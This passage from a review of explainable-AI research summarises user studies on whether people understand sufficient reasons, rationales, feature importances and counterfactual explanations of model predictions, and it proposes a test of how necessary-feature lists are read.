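No published study seems to have tested whether people understand exact sufficient reasons, necessary features or relevant features, or whether any of these help people make better decisions. The closest studies used approximate explanations or other kinds of explanation.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) tested conditions found by an adapted version of Anchors, a tool whose results Darwiche and Hirth regard as approximations of sufficient reasons. Participants saw an image, a model's prediction and an explanation, and were asked to predict how the model would behave on other images. The explanation either gave conditions under which the prediction should hold or scored the importance of concepts in the image. Participants given conditions did better by 3.0% on coverage, which is how often they made a prediction, and by 8.1% on precision, which is how often they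 were right. In a separate task, explanations of what would change the prediction did better than the scores by 6.8% on coverage and 14.2% on precision. These results suggest that people can use conditions and possible changes to predict a model's behaviour, but the conditions were not proven to be sufficient or minimal.

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people read extracts from film reviews and guessed how a model had labelled each review. They guessed correctly 61% of the time with extracts chosen by an explanation method and limited to 10% of the text, and 63% of the time with random extracts of the same length. More text seemed to help until people had about 40% of it. This is some evidence against always presenting a smallest sufficient reason, although words in a review depend on their context more than the columns of a loan application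 do. It also complicates the case for short explanations that Koriche and colleagues make from the limits of memory, because a list short enough to remember can still leave out what a person needs to understand the decision.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study for judging the risk of misreading. The researchers told 200 people in the United Kingdom about models that predicted a high or low risk of chronic disease from seven health measurements. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression model, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of how the prediction changes with two features, a list of feature importances, and a counterfactual, a small change that would alter the prediction. All the explanations were faithful to the models, so any misunderstanding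 came from how people read them.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For example, a chart of feature importances shows how much the model relies on body mass index and insulin, but not whether raising them would increase the predicted risk.

Participants were better at judging what an explanation showed than at recognising what they could not conclude from it. Feature importances and the two-feature charts were the easiest to understand, but they were more likely to mislead people than counterfactuals or the models themselves. Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident than those who recognised that the explanation did not give enough information to answer the question.

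Lists of necessary features might well carry the same risk, because they are short, use familiar names and look easy to understand, much like a chart of feature importances. But each entry also describes what a single change could do, as a counterfactual does, and counterfactuals were among the less misleading explanations in this study. Researchers could settle which resemblance matters more by using Xuan and colleagues' method. They could tell participants that having one or two leaves was necessary for classifying a certain plant as a Cattleya, and then ask whether every Cattleya has one or two leaves. The correct answer would be that they cannot infer this from the explanation.
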